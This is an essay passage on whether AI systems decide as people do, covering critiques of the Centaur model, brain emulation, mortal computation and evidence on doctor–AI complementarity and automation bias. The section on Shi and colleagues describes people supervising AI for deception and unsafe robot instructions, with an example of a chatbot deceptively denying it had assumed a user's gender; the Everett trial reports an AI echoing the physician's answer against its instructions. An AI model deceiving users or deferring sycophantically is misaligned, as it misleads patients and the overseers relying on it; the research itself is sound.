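In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) compare Centaur to someone who reads the beginning of a story about a person in an experiment and then writes what happens next. In every experiment, Centaur takes the text so far and produces the next token. They conclude that its 160 tasks are really one task, and that it is not a step towards a general theory of the mind.

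That conclusion seems too quick. At a coarse enough level, a person in 160 experiments is also doing one thing, turning sensory signals into muscle movements. The tasks differ in what happens between the signals and the movements, and the same might be true inside Centaur's network. But Orr and colleagues are right that predicting a choice is not the same as making it. After ten years in the job, a practice manager may be able to predict exactly which patients a doctor will refer without ever weighing a symptom.

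The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* welcomes the collection of experiments but objects that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't explain it, and that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human thinking. O'Grady (2025) reports in a *Science* news story that critics found Centaur could recall far too many digits and respond at superhuman speed. This is a serious fault in a model of human decisions. A GP, for example, relies on rules of thumb partly because she can't hold twenty years of records in her head, and a model without that limit doesn't need them.

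Centaur contains no theory of how people decide, but the Centaur paper includes one example of its predictions leading to an explanation. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers asked another LLM, DeepSeek-R1, to describe how people chose. According to its description, they picked the product with more good ratings and consulted the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a formula, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the formula did not. In those cases, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers then blended the two rules into a revised formula, which fitted the data as well as Centaur did and which people can understand.

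### The Lapiths against the Centaur

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that people too readily infer a human-like process from human-like choices. To show how easily other systems produce such choices, they gave five general LLMs information about the rewards in the two-step task and compared the models' answers with human ones. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51 on the magic-carpet version.

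However, the information included whether each alien had treasure on the current trial, which no participant could have known before choosing. When the researchers removed this detail, Llama 4 Maverick's score worsened to 0.67 and GPT-5.1's to 0.69, about what guessing would give. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary LLMs can match Centaur given the same information as a player. The researchers also had to estimate probabilities by asking each question 150 times, so they advise caution about comparing the scores.

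Their brain test has a similar problem. They showed LLMs an example of activity levels in 14 brain regions and asked them to write down levels for every decision in the game. The answers correlated with real scans at up to 0.93, whereas Centaur's best correlation was about 0.37. But a model can score highly on the new test by giving the same answer for every decision. Suppose three regions have activity levels of 10, 5 and 1 on one decision and 11, 4 and 1 on the next. A model that answers 9, 5 and 2 both times gets a correlation of about 0.99 or higher each time without predicting any of the change. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the figures aren't comparable. Their result is a good reason to distrust high correlations in general, but it doesn't account for Centaur's result, because Centaur's test measured changes within each region.

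They are more persuasive when they compare Centaur with theories of how people play the game. They drew four requirements from those theories: learning from each reward during play, planning by combining the ships' routes with the value of each planet, remembering the first choice until the outcome arrives, and having limited memory. They judged that Centaur met only the third. Their point about limited memory is hard to dispute, since Centaur has access to the whole session.

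The conclusions about learning and planning are less certain. Centaur's weights stay fixed during the game, but its internal activity changes with each result it receives, and that activity might track the values of the ships and planets. The researchers inferred from the network's general design that it doesn't plan, without examining what this particular network computes.

If a successor to Centaur predicted every one of a doctor's referrals, it would show that a machine can reproduce her behaviour, including her lapses on a Friday afternoon, but not how the machine does so. Such a model would have uses. Binz and colleagues mention simulating patients to train psychiatrists and forecasting how people would respond to a new policy. But a hospital choosing a system to make referrals would want it to catch the cancers she misses rather than repeat her lapses.

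### Better assistants, poorer imitations

Developers mostly want correct answers too, and this seems to be making their models behave less like people. Binz and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions given further training (post-training) to follow instructions, reason through problems or handle images. They used Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,000 people.

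Newer base models in the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, predicted people better than older ones. But post-training for any of the three purposes nearly always made a model worse at this, and the loss has grown. The gap between a base model and its instruction-following version, in standard deviations, was as follows:

| Generation | Average loss of human-likeness |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
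| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The losses were largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. For reasoning, the researchers suggest that base models learn human biases from human writing, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. For example, if a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10p, but the correct answer is 5p. A model of human behaviour should often give the answer 10p, but a developer selling an assistant will train it to answer 5p.

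The researchers found that the most common answer from post-trained models matched the most common human answer less often. Lower variability alone would not explain this, because the two answers would still match.

These effects are small by the usual standards of psychology. They also come from models whose base versions are public, which excludes most of the leading commercial systems, so we can only guess at the trend in those. A model's answers can also become less like people's while its way of reaching them becomes more like theirs, or the reverse. Still, the evidence is against any general drift towards human-like choices in the products people use.

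Asking a model to play a particular person doesn't reverse the effect. The researchers told models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire answers, but this made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person. So a hospital couldn't simulate one of its own GPs just by describing her to a chatbot.

### Networks that learn to make our mistakes

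To copy how people decide, researchers need a system that reaches the same choices by the same steps. One approach is to train a network on human behaviour and then examine how it makes its choices. In 2025 Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar did this with networks of only one to four units, fitted to the choices of individual people and animals in six reward-learning tasks. The networks often predicted those choices better than standard psychological models. They were also small enough for the researchers to plot how each win or loss changed a network's state, and so to see the strategy it had learned.

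Errors are especially useful for this comparison, because there are many ways to get a task right but fewer ways to reproduce a person's pattern of mistakes. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, to reproduce the characteristic mistakes of humans and animals in a cognitive task. Earlier researchers had usually adjusted a network's design or training goal by hand until its behaviour looked right. Activity inside the trained networks showed several qualitative features that other researchers had recorded in the brains of macaques. Nobody had trained the networks on those recordings, so the similarity is better evidence of a shared process than matching choices would be. The evidence is still limited, because it concerns broad features of the activity in one kind of task.

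Larger networks can expose gaps in theories of human choice. Oh and Gobet describe a network that Peterson and colleagues trained on about 13,000 choices between gambles. It recovered the principle that each extra pound won or lost matters less than the one before, which is central to prospect theory, the leading psychological account of such choices. It also captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. Another team trained networks on 82.8 million moves in the game four-in-a-row and found systematic failures in a model of how people search for moves.

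If this work succeeded completely, it would show that a machine can go through the same steps as a person on the tasks studied. That would refute the claim that machines must decide differently, at least for those tasks. It would not show that the method scales up to a medical consultation, where the doctor draws on language, memory, vision and her sense of what the patient is afraid to say.

Neuroscientists have an obvious reason to do this research, but AI developers have a reason to borrow from it only where the human process is better than their own. People learn from far fewer examples than LLMs do, so a developer who found out how might copy that part of the process, but would have no reason to copy the mistakes that Radmard and colleagues reproduced. The result will probably be a machine that shares a few methods with the brain but otherwise works differently.

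### Copying the brain itself

Brain emulation would copy every step, so nobody would need to know which ones matter. Researchers would record the structure of a particular brain in enough detail for a computer to calculate what that brain would do. Unlike the gradual replacement of neurons, this is a research programme, and it has produced results in small animals.

A brain emulation needs a map of which neurons connect to which, called a connectome. It also needs data on whether each connection excites or inhibits, how strong it is, how each cell responds, and how all of this changes with experience and with chemicals such as hormones. It needs a body too, or a simulation of one, because a brain continually receives signals from the body it controls. An emulated GP with no heartbeat or gut might lack the unease that helps her spot a sick patient.

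Biologists published a nearly complete wiring map of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but they still can't predict everything the worm does from the map alone.

The fruit fly is the most impressive case so far. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple simulation from its wiring and a prediction of which chemical each neuron releases. When they switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to neurons that make the fly extend its mouthparts, and the simulation correctly identified neurons that real flies need for feeding.

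Janne Lappalainen and colleagues instead used training to fill in the missing cell properties. They gave a network the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and adjusted the unknown values until the network could detect motion. Its neurons then responded much as real ones had in experiments. Other researchers have built detailed simulated fly bodies that walk and fly, but in a prominent 2025 example the controllers were artificial networks trained for the purpose, not copies of the fly's brain.

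These simulations reproduce particular circuits and reflexes. They don't show that a simulated fly would learn from a bad experience as a real one does, or that it would make the same choices as the fly whose brain was sliced to make the map.

A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google described a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, made from 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) of images. A whole brain is around 1.2 million times as large, so imaging it at the same resolution would produce about 1.7 million petabytes. Better compression and faster microscopes could make this easier, but researchers would still have to measure or infer what each cell and connection does.

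Even a successful copy of a brain might explain very little. Da Pelo and colleagues quote Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark that "the best material model of a cat is another, or preferably the same, cat". If someone emulated a doctor's brain without understanding it, we couldn't explain the decisions of either the doctor or the copy. We could at least experiment on the copy, for example by changing one connection and running the same consultation again.

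An emulation that kept making the same decisions as the doctor, in new situations and by the same chain of causes, would be the clearest refutation of step 2 of the five-step case, because it would show that a digital machine can decide as she does. Searle's followers could still deny that it was conscious, and it would not show whether LLMs decide that way.

There are medical reasons to pursue brain emulation, such as testing treatments for brain disease, but it is hard to justify as a way of making referrals. The emulated doctor would miss the same cancers as the original, and if she could suffer, the hospital would also have to consider whether it was entitled to run her all night.

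### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

Someone could instead imitate the brain's way of computing without copying any particular brain. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has contrasted this way of computing with digital computation. He calls digital computation immortal because engineers can load an LLM's weights onto new chips if the old ones burn out.

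Mortal computation, as he calls it, gives up the separation of software from hardware. Each machine would learn to exploit the quirks of its own analogue hardware. Its weights would be useless in a machine with different quirks, so the knowledge would die with the hardware. Brains are like this, since one person's connection strengths would not work in another person's brain.

The attraction is lower energy use. Digital chips use a lot of power to make every operation exact. A brain tolerates imprecise parts and runs on about 20 watts, while a single high-end AI chip can draw 700.

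The drawback is that mortal machines would have to teach one another, as people do. A trainee who learns only from seeing whether a doctor refers each patient gets at most one bit from each decision. Copying a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights transfers more than a trillion bits at once. Digital copies can also learn from different patients and then pool the changes to their weights. Hinton came to think this might make digital intelligence the better kind, as long as energy is affordable.

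Mortal machines couldn't copy themselves, and each would learn from a single stream of experience, so they would share some of the limits that Griffiths says shape human thought. They might therefore come to think more like people, though an octopus also has a mortal brain and doesn't think like a person. Mortal machines would meet Jaeger's objection about the separation of software from hardware, but not his demand that a decider make and maintain itself.

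Developers' interest in such hardware will probably depend on the price of electricity and on whether anyone finds a learning method that works well on it. They can also get some of the energy savings without mortality. Intel's Loihi chips, for example, imitate the brain by sending signals only when something happens, but they are digital, so their contents can still be copied. Copying also lets a hospital test one referral system thoroughly and then install exact copies in every clinic, whereas it would have to examine mortal machines one by one, as it does doctors.

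## Whether different errors make a better team

If machines go on working differently from people, a doctor and an AI may fail on different patients, and each could then correct some of the other's mistakes. Steps 3 and 4 of the five-step case depend on this. Researchers speak of complementarity when the two together decide better than the better of them would alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as

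$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{human}},\, L_{\text{AI}})$$

where each $L$ measures the errors made on the same set of cases. This is a demanding standard. An AI that lifts a doctor from 75% to 85% has certainly helped her, but if the AI alone would have scored 90%, the patients would have done better without her.

### How much a team could gain

Suppose a doctor and an AI judge the same cases separately. The doctor is right in a share $h$ of them, the AI is right in a share $a$, and both are right in a share $b$. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, $b$ would equal $ha$. In practice $b$ is usually larger, because a hard case tends to be hard for both. The error correlation $\varphi$ measures the excess:

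$$\varphi = \frac{b - ha}{\sqrt{h(1-h)\,a(1-a)}}$$

The opportunity is the share of cases in which the doctor is right and the AI wrong. Whenever the doctor is right, the AI is either right too or wrong, so the opportunity is $h - b$. Putting in the value of $b$ from the first equation gives

$$\text{opportunity} = h(1-a) - \varphi\sqrt{h(1-h)\,a(1-a)}$$

The doctor can also replace a correct answer from the AI with a wrong one. The share of cases in which she is wrong and the AI is right is $a(1-h)$ minus the same square-root term. Shi and colleagues, whose experiment comes next, call this share the risk. A perfect chooser, who took the right answer whenever either the doctor or the AI had it, would be more accurate than the better of the two by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

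The table pairs a doctor who is right 80% of the time with increasingly accurate AIs. A "split" is a case that only one of them gets right. The last column gives the share of splits that someone choosing between their answers must settle correctly to match the accuracy of the doctor or the AI, whichever is higher.

| AI accuracy | Most the opportunity could be | Opportunity if errors are unrelated | Opportunity at a correlation of 0.4 | Splits to settle correctly at 0.4 |
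|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 24% | 16.7% | 71% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 9.6% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 8% | 3.2% | 80% |
| 95% | 5% | 4% | 0.5% | 97% |

The opportunity can never exceed the AI's error rate, $1-a$, because a doctor can correct only the mistakes that the AI makes. It therefore shrinks as the AI improves, however good or unusual the doctor's thinking is. It also becomes harder to use. When the AI is 95% accurate, the doctor is right in about one of every 31 disagreements, so she has to recognise that one and defer to the AI in the other 30.

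A higher correlation also reduces the opportunity. If engineers made an AI reason so much like a doctor that it fell for the same misleading symptoms, the doctor could add less, even if the AI's accuracy stayed the same. The further training that makes LLMs less like people might increase the opportunity, but developers use it to raise accuracy, and higher accuracy reduces the opportunity.

### An opportunity of one case in eight

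*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured these quantities on 3,957 items, most of them tasks that people do when they supervise AI systems. Raters judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, decided whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous instruction, or checked facts. The researchers recruited 416 people online, took the most common answer of three raters as the human answer, and compared it with the answers of two commercial models, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

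The people were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Their answers fell out like this:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect chooser would have reached 78.0%, nearly 13 points above Sonnet alone. On the items that the researchers held back for testing, the error correlation between people and models was 0.41, whereas between Sonnet and Gemini it was 0.60. With the accuracies above, a correlation of 0.41 gives an opportunity of about 12%, close to the one observed. If people had erred as much like Sonnet as Gemini did, the opportunity would have been about 8%:

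$$0.625 \times 0.347 - 0.60\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375 \times 0.653 \times 0.347} \approx 0.079$$

So people were useful partners partly because their mistakes differed from Sonnet's. On seven of the eight sets of items, they corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate overall. On robot tasks that named specific objects and actions, people refused more often than Sonnet. They refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused two that they accepted. But they also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused one that they accepted.

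A correlation of 0.41 is still well above zero. However differently a person and an LLM reach a judgement, both got more than a fifth of these items wrong. This is direct evidence against the assumption that a different process has entirely different weaknesses.

The size of the opportunity also depends partly on how Shi and colleagues chose the items. They kept only sets on which a screening model scored below 70%, since otherwise people would have had little to correct. They rejected one test of whether models can detect hidden flaws in code because the screening model scored 95.8%. High scores were the most common reason for leaving a test out. The 12.7% therefore describes tasks that are hard for current models, and a hospital shouldn't expect the same figure for routine referrals.

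### What happened when the AI gave advice

Patients benefit from this opportunity only if somebody can tell which answer to take. Shi and colleagues first tried helping the raters. In one form of assistance, Sonnet supplied up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The raters saw the answers in random order, without Sonnet's confidence in each, so that they wouldn't simply pick the one with the highest confidence.

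With Sonnet's help, the raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, and rose by 7.3 points on the items it got right. That cut the opportunity from 12.7% to about 7% and, by the formula above, raised the correlation between their errors and Sonnet's to about 0.62, roughly the same as between another LLM's errors and Sonnet's.

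One item shows how this can happen. A user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders applied to "my demographic", and the chatbot picked the one that fits men. When the user then asked for a definite answer about their gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information about it. The answer key classed this reply as deceptive because the chatbot had just relied on an assumption about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters agreed. Two of the three raters who read Sonnet's suggestions said the reply was honest, although the suggestions included the correct reading.

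This is automation bias. A second form of assistance had a similar effect. Gemini broke each item into smaller questions and filled in the answers where its confidence was high, leaving the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of items, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so the raters mostly reviewed its answers and added few of their own.

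The researchers collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies and can't show that they assigned raters at random, so some of the drop may come from differences between the groups. On questions about bias and fairness, both forms of assistance raised the raters' accuracy by more than 30 points. Still, the pattern shows why a hospital can't judge an assistant by whether it makes doctors more accurate on average, because an assistant can do that while stopping doctors from making the corrections the hospital employs them to make.

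The alternative was to leave people's answers unchanged and have software choose between them and the AI's, based on how confident each was or how far repeated answers agreed. Across 260 combinations of items, confidence measures and human–AI pairings, the average result was 0.3 points below whichever of the two did better alone, even when the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

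Confidence was too weak a guide to which answers were right. When one correct and one incorrect answer from Sonnet were compared at random, the correct one had the higher stated confidence only 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement among the human raters did worse, at 64%. In 39 cases on unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times while the people were right, and the software chose Sonnet's answer in every case. A doctor who relied on the AI to flag its own doubtful cases would not be shown errors like these.

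### Formulas, chess and a hundred experiments

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, for outcomes such as success in training or recovery from mental illness. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of the roughly twenty studies he reviewed. Dellermann and colleagues cite him as evidence that machines are better than people at weighing several factors consistently, but they think people have an advantage in "broken-leg" cases. The name comes from Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

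In broken-leg cases, a person can improve on the formula because they have information it lacks. But people also see broken legs where there are none. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula found too many exceptions, so their mistaken corrections outnumbered the good ones. A GP who overrules a low risk score because the patient "just doesn't look right" may have noticed something important, or she may be reacting to a cancer that was missed last month.

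Chess is the most famous example of success by human–machine teams, and it also shows how such success can end. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs using several ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their skill in managing the programs, which let them notice when the programs disagreed and examine those positions more deeply.

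Chess programs then kept improving. By the late 2010s, many strong players thought that a human partner added little or nothing to the best programs, at least at normal playing speeds. People still thought as differently from the programs as before, but $1-a$, the share of positions in which the program was wrong and a person could correct it, had fallen almost to zero.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) at MIT gathered the evidence from other fields. They collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They expressed every difference as Hedges' $g$, which is in units of standard deviations and corrects for small samples. A negative value below means the team did worse than the better of the two alone.

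| Experiments | Team compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 |

Only 34 of the 370 measured effects came from creative tasks, so the gain on those tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between creating and deciding was statistically significant. Human-AI teams outperformed people working alone, with an effect size of 0.64. So AI assistance typically helped people, but people who made the final decision typically made the AI's answers worse.

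The bottom two rows matter most for the referral. In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team 69%, so the participants would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave. If the person's and the AI's errors were unrelated, the AI was right in 69% of the hotel reviews on which they disagreed, and the participants chose the right answer in only about 60% of them.

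Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They may be right, but part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. People made the final choice in over 95% of these experiments, and they tend to move only part of the way towards advice. A modest improvement on their own score is enough to outperform both the person and the AI working alone if the person was already better than the AI, but not if the person was much worse.

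These were mostly older kinds of AI, so the result could have been out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes LLMs, with 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of 1,955 measured effects, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did the searching, reading and extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Even so, the newer studies barely overlap with the older ones, and their results go in the same direction.

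Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers warn that these experiments may also differ in other ways. The earlier review found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. In nearly all the others, the AI made a complete decision and a person then made the same decision again.

Many of these experiments also put the human at a disadvantage. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* that researchers often asked untrained people to do expert work, or showed them only what the machine saw. A GP has years of training and can see the patient, so studies of doctors are better evidence about her than the average result is.

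### Doctors working with language models

The first well-known trial with an LLM was discouraging. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how researchers in 2024 gave 50 physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases. Those who could consult an LLM scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

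One possible reason was that the physicians didn't know how to use the LLM. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) therefore built a version of GPT-4 that worked through each case with the clinician, set out where the two agreed and disagreed, and commented on both views. They randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see the AI's opinion first or to give their own first.

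| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians who gave their opinion first, then saw the AI's | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% in the results, 90% in the abstract |

The better design clearly helped the physicians, and most of their changes were improvements. Among those who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But neither group beat the AI, so the trial showed no sign of complementarity. It was also too small to show that the groups did worse than the AI, since the researchers graded only 30 of the AI's own answers.

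An unplanned result of the trial shows that an AI can also depend on the doctor. The researchers told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's opinion, which was in the same message. The transcripts suggested that it often didn't, and that the physician's answer influenced its own. Such a second opinion is worth less than it seems, because a doctor who has missed a cancer may receive a fluent confirmation of her mistake.

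Combining human and AI opinions has worked better when neither side saw the other's. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians had already entered more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses. They gave the same cases to five LLMs and merged their lists with the physicians' by a fixed rule. Each diagnosis earned points for its place on a list, with second place worth half as much as first, and lists from more accurate sources counted for more.

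Suppose a physician lists an ulcer first and bowel cancer second, while an LLM lists bowel cancer first and anaemia second. A first place is worth 1 point and a second place 0.5, and the LLM's points are multiplied by 1.5. The ulcer gets 1 point, anaemia gets 0.75, and bowel cancer gets 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The merged list therefore puts bowel cancer first, without anyone having to choose between the physician's list and the LLM's.

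The five LLMs together did better than 85% of the physicians on the cases those physicians had solved, but adding physicians' lists to theirs improved the result further. Depending on the model, an LLM left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and a single physician listed it in about a third of those. A physician could therefore make up for an LLM's miss in about 10% to 20% of all cases. Adding one of the better LLMs to a group of physicians also helped more than adding another physician, as expected if an LLM is accurate and less likely to repeat the group's mistakes.

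The kind of question may partly explain why a fixed rule succeeded here but failed for Shi and colleagues. There are thousands of possible diagnoses, so two mistaken sources will often name different ones, and agreement is a good sign that both are right. When the question is whether a message is deceptive, two mistaken sources must give the same answer, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. A referral is also a yes-or-no decision, so a practice might gain more by merging opinions about what is wrong with the patient than by merging votes on whether to refer her.

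The study is a limited guide to practice. Zöller and colleagues combined answers that physicians had given earlier, so no patient was waiting for a diagnosis. The LLMs they used dated from 2023 and 2024, and a current model would probably miss fewer diagnoses, leaving fewer for physicians to catch.

Doctors who see the AI's answer can be misled by it when it is wrong, an effect known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. The figures for the most experienced radiologists were 82% and 46%.

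These figures compare good advice with bad, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without advice. Another study, of 223 health professionals, also measured their unaided accuracy. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were on their own. An AI that erred as often as the simulated one in the mammogram study would be a poor product, and doctors might learn to distrust it. A more reliable AI gives them less reason to stay alert, so they may be even less prepared for its rare mistakes.

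Doctors don't always copy the AI, though. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This suggests that the physicians weren't adopting the chatbot's assessments wholesale. It could also mean that the assessments had little influence on their decisions, in which case the chatbot didn't bias the physicians, but they weren't working with it much as a team.

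### When a team gains

When a team can only choose between two finished answers, it can do better than its better member only if each member is sometimes right where the other is wrong. If the AI is right about every patient the doctor is right about, and some others, their errors differ, but she can't correct any of the AI's. When the two can exchange information, they may improve even without meeting this condition. For example, the doctor may mention that the patient has started taking iron tablets, the AI may then reinterpret the blood count, and they may reach a diagnosis that neither had proposed.

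Different errors are not enough to make a better team, as the unused 12.7% shows. A difference *in kind* between living beings and machines is neither necessary nor sufficient. Two GPs have the same sort of brain and still make mistakes with different patients, which is why second opinions help, and groups of physicians in Zöller's study did better as they grew. People and chess programs differ in kind, yet people can add almost nothing to the programs' play. Defenders of the five-step case therefore need to support step 3 with measured errors rather than an argument about metabolism or tokens.

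The evidence most favours pairing a person with an AI when the two are about equally good, or the person is better, and each has information the other lacks. It helps if each commits to an answer before seeing the other's, as the physicians and LLMs did in Zöller's study. Shi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence but no verdict. For a referral, the AI might show the GP that her patient has lost six kilos in a year and leave the conclusion to her.

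But if the AI is much better than the doctor, keeping their judgements separate also preserves mistakes that the AI could have helped the doctor avoid. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally, which a doctor would not. Suppose that over 1,000 patients, a GP's corrections catch three cancers the AI would have missed but cause 60 needless referrals. Her corrections lower the team's accuracy by 5.7 points. But if a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as a needless referral, as the 3% threshold implies, catching three cancers justifies up to about 96 needless referrals, so she has done more good than harm. Before giving her credit, the practice should check whether the AI could have caught the same three cancers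 with fewer extra referrals by using a lower threshold.

Ferrario and colleagues add that complementarity does not account for cost and can hold between two poor decision-makers. A person who is right 30% of the time and an AI that is right 32% of the time are complementary if they reach 35% together, but that is still far too inaccurate for patient care. A team can also improve overall while doing worse for some groups of patients. Because measuring complementarity requires knowing the right answers, a hospital can establish it only from past cases and must check again whenever the AI changes.

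A practice could make that check by having its GPs record a decision before they see the AI's, and later counting how often each was right when the other was wrong. It would need many patients, because the cases that only the doctor gets right may be rare. If the opportunity is 0.5%, as for the 95% accurate AI in the first table, the practice should expect only two such cases among 400 patients, and about 62 that only the AI gets right. With numbers like these, the practice would need a reason other than accuracy to have the doctor review the AI's decisions.

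## Whether people should keep the last word where machines decide better

Suppose an AI that makes referrals alone misses 10 of every 100 bowel cancers, and that when doctors can overrule it, 14 are missed and just as many people are referred needlessly. In a region with 5,000 cases a year, giving doctors the last word would mean 200 more missed cancers annually. Nobody has shown such figures for referrals in practice, but experiments on human–AI teams make them believable. Accuracy would then be a reason to let the AI decide, and anyone who still wanted doctors to have the last word would need a reason that outweighed the additional missed cancers.

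### What a human decider costs

People who would let the machine decide argue that a health minister who knew these figures and still required a doctor's signature would be choosing to let the 200 cancers be missed. Human errors seldom make the news, because they happen one at a time and look like bad luck.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the courts. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail in New York City, where judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. Missed court dates could have fallen by up to 25% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 42% fewer people with no more missed dates. Either gain could have come with smaller racial disparities. These are estimates,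 because the researchers had to infer what jailed defendants would have done from similar people whom more lenient judges had released.

Judges also disagree. When researchers gave 208 US federal judges the same 16 invented cases in 1981, the judges all agreed to impose a prison term in only three. A 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings found that favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero over a session, then recovered after a meal break. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last, so hunger may have had little to do with it. A fixed formula gives the same answer to the same case at any time of day. Its biases are also easier to look for, because someone can rerun a case with only the defendant's race changed, although this test can miss bias if the formula uses postcodes, which may carry much of the same information.

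The usual reply is that a biased AI left unsupervised could make its mistakes on a massive scale, as one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British body that collects scientists' comments for journalists, put it. A model that doesn't account for the fact that iron tablets can hide a bleeding tumour endangers patients in every hospital that installs it, while a doctor who makes the same mistake endangers only her own. This is a good reason for somebody to watch the results and be able to switch the model off, but a weaker reason for a doctor to approve each referral, particularly if that step makes the results worse.

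### Deciding and choosing

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought some decisions should be left to people, however accurate computers became. In 1966 he had published ELIZA, a simple chatbot that could imitate a psychotherapist, and he was dismayed that some psychiatrists took it as a step towards automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he accepted that computers might make legal and psychiatric decisions, and even get some of them right, but he objected to giving them such tasks because they would reach their answers on grounds that no human being should accept.

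Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which is calculation and can in principle be automated, from choosing, which depends on judgement about what matters. He thought this judgement came from living a human life. In this sense, a GP who compares a patient's 6% cancer risk with a 3% threshold for investigation is deciding. The committee that set the threshold had to choose how many needless investigations were acceptable to avoid missing one cancer. The patient also chooses if she turns down a colonoscopy because she would rather not know.

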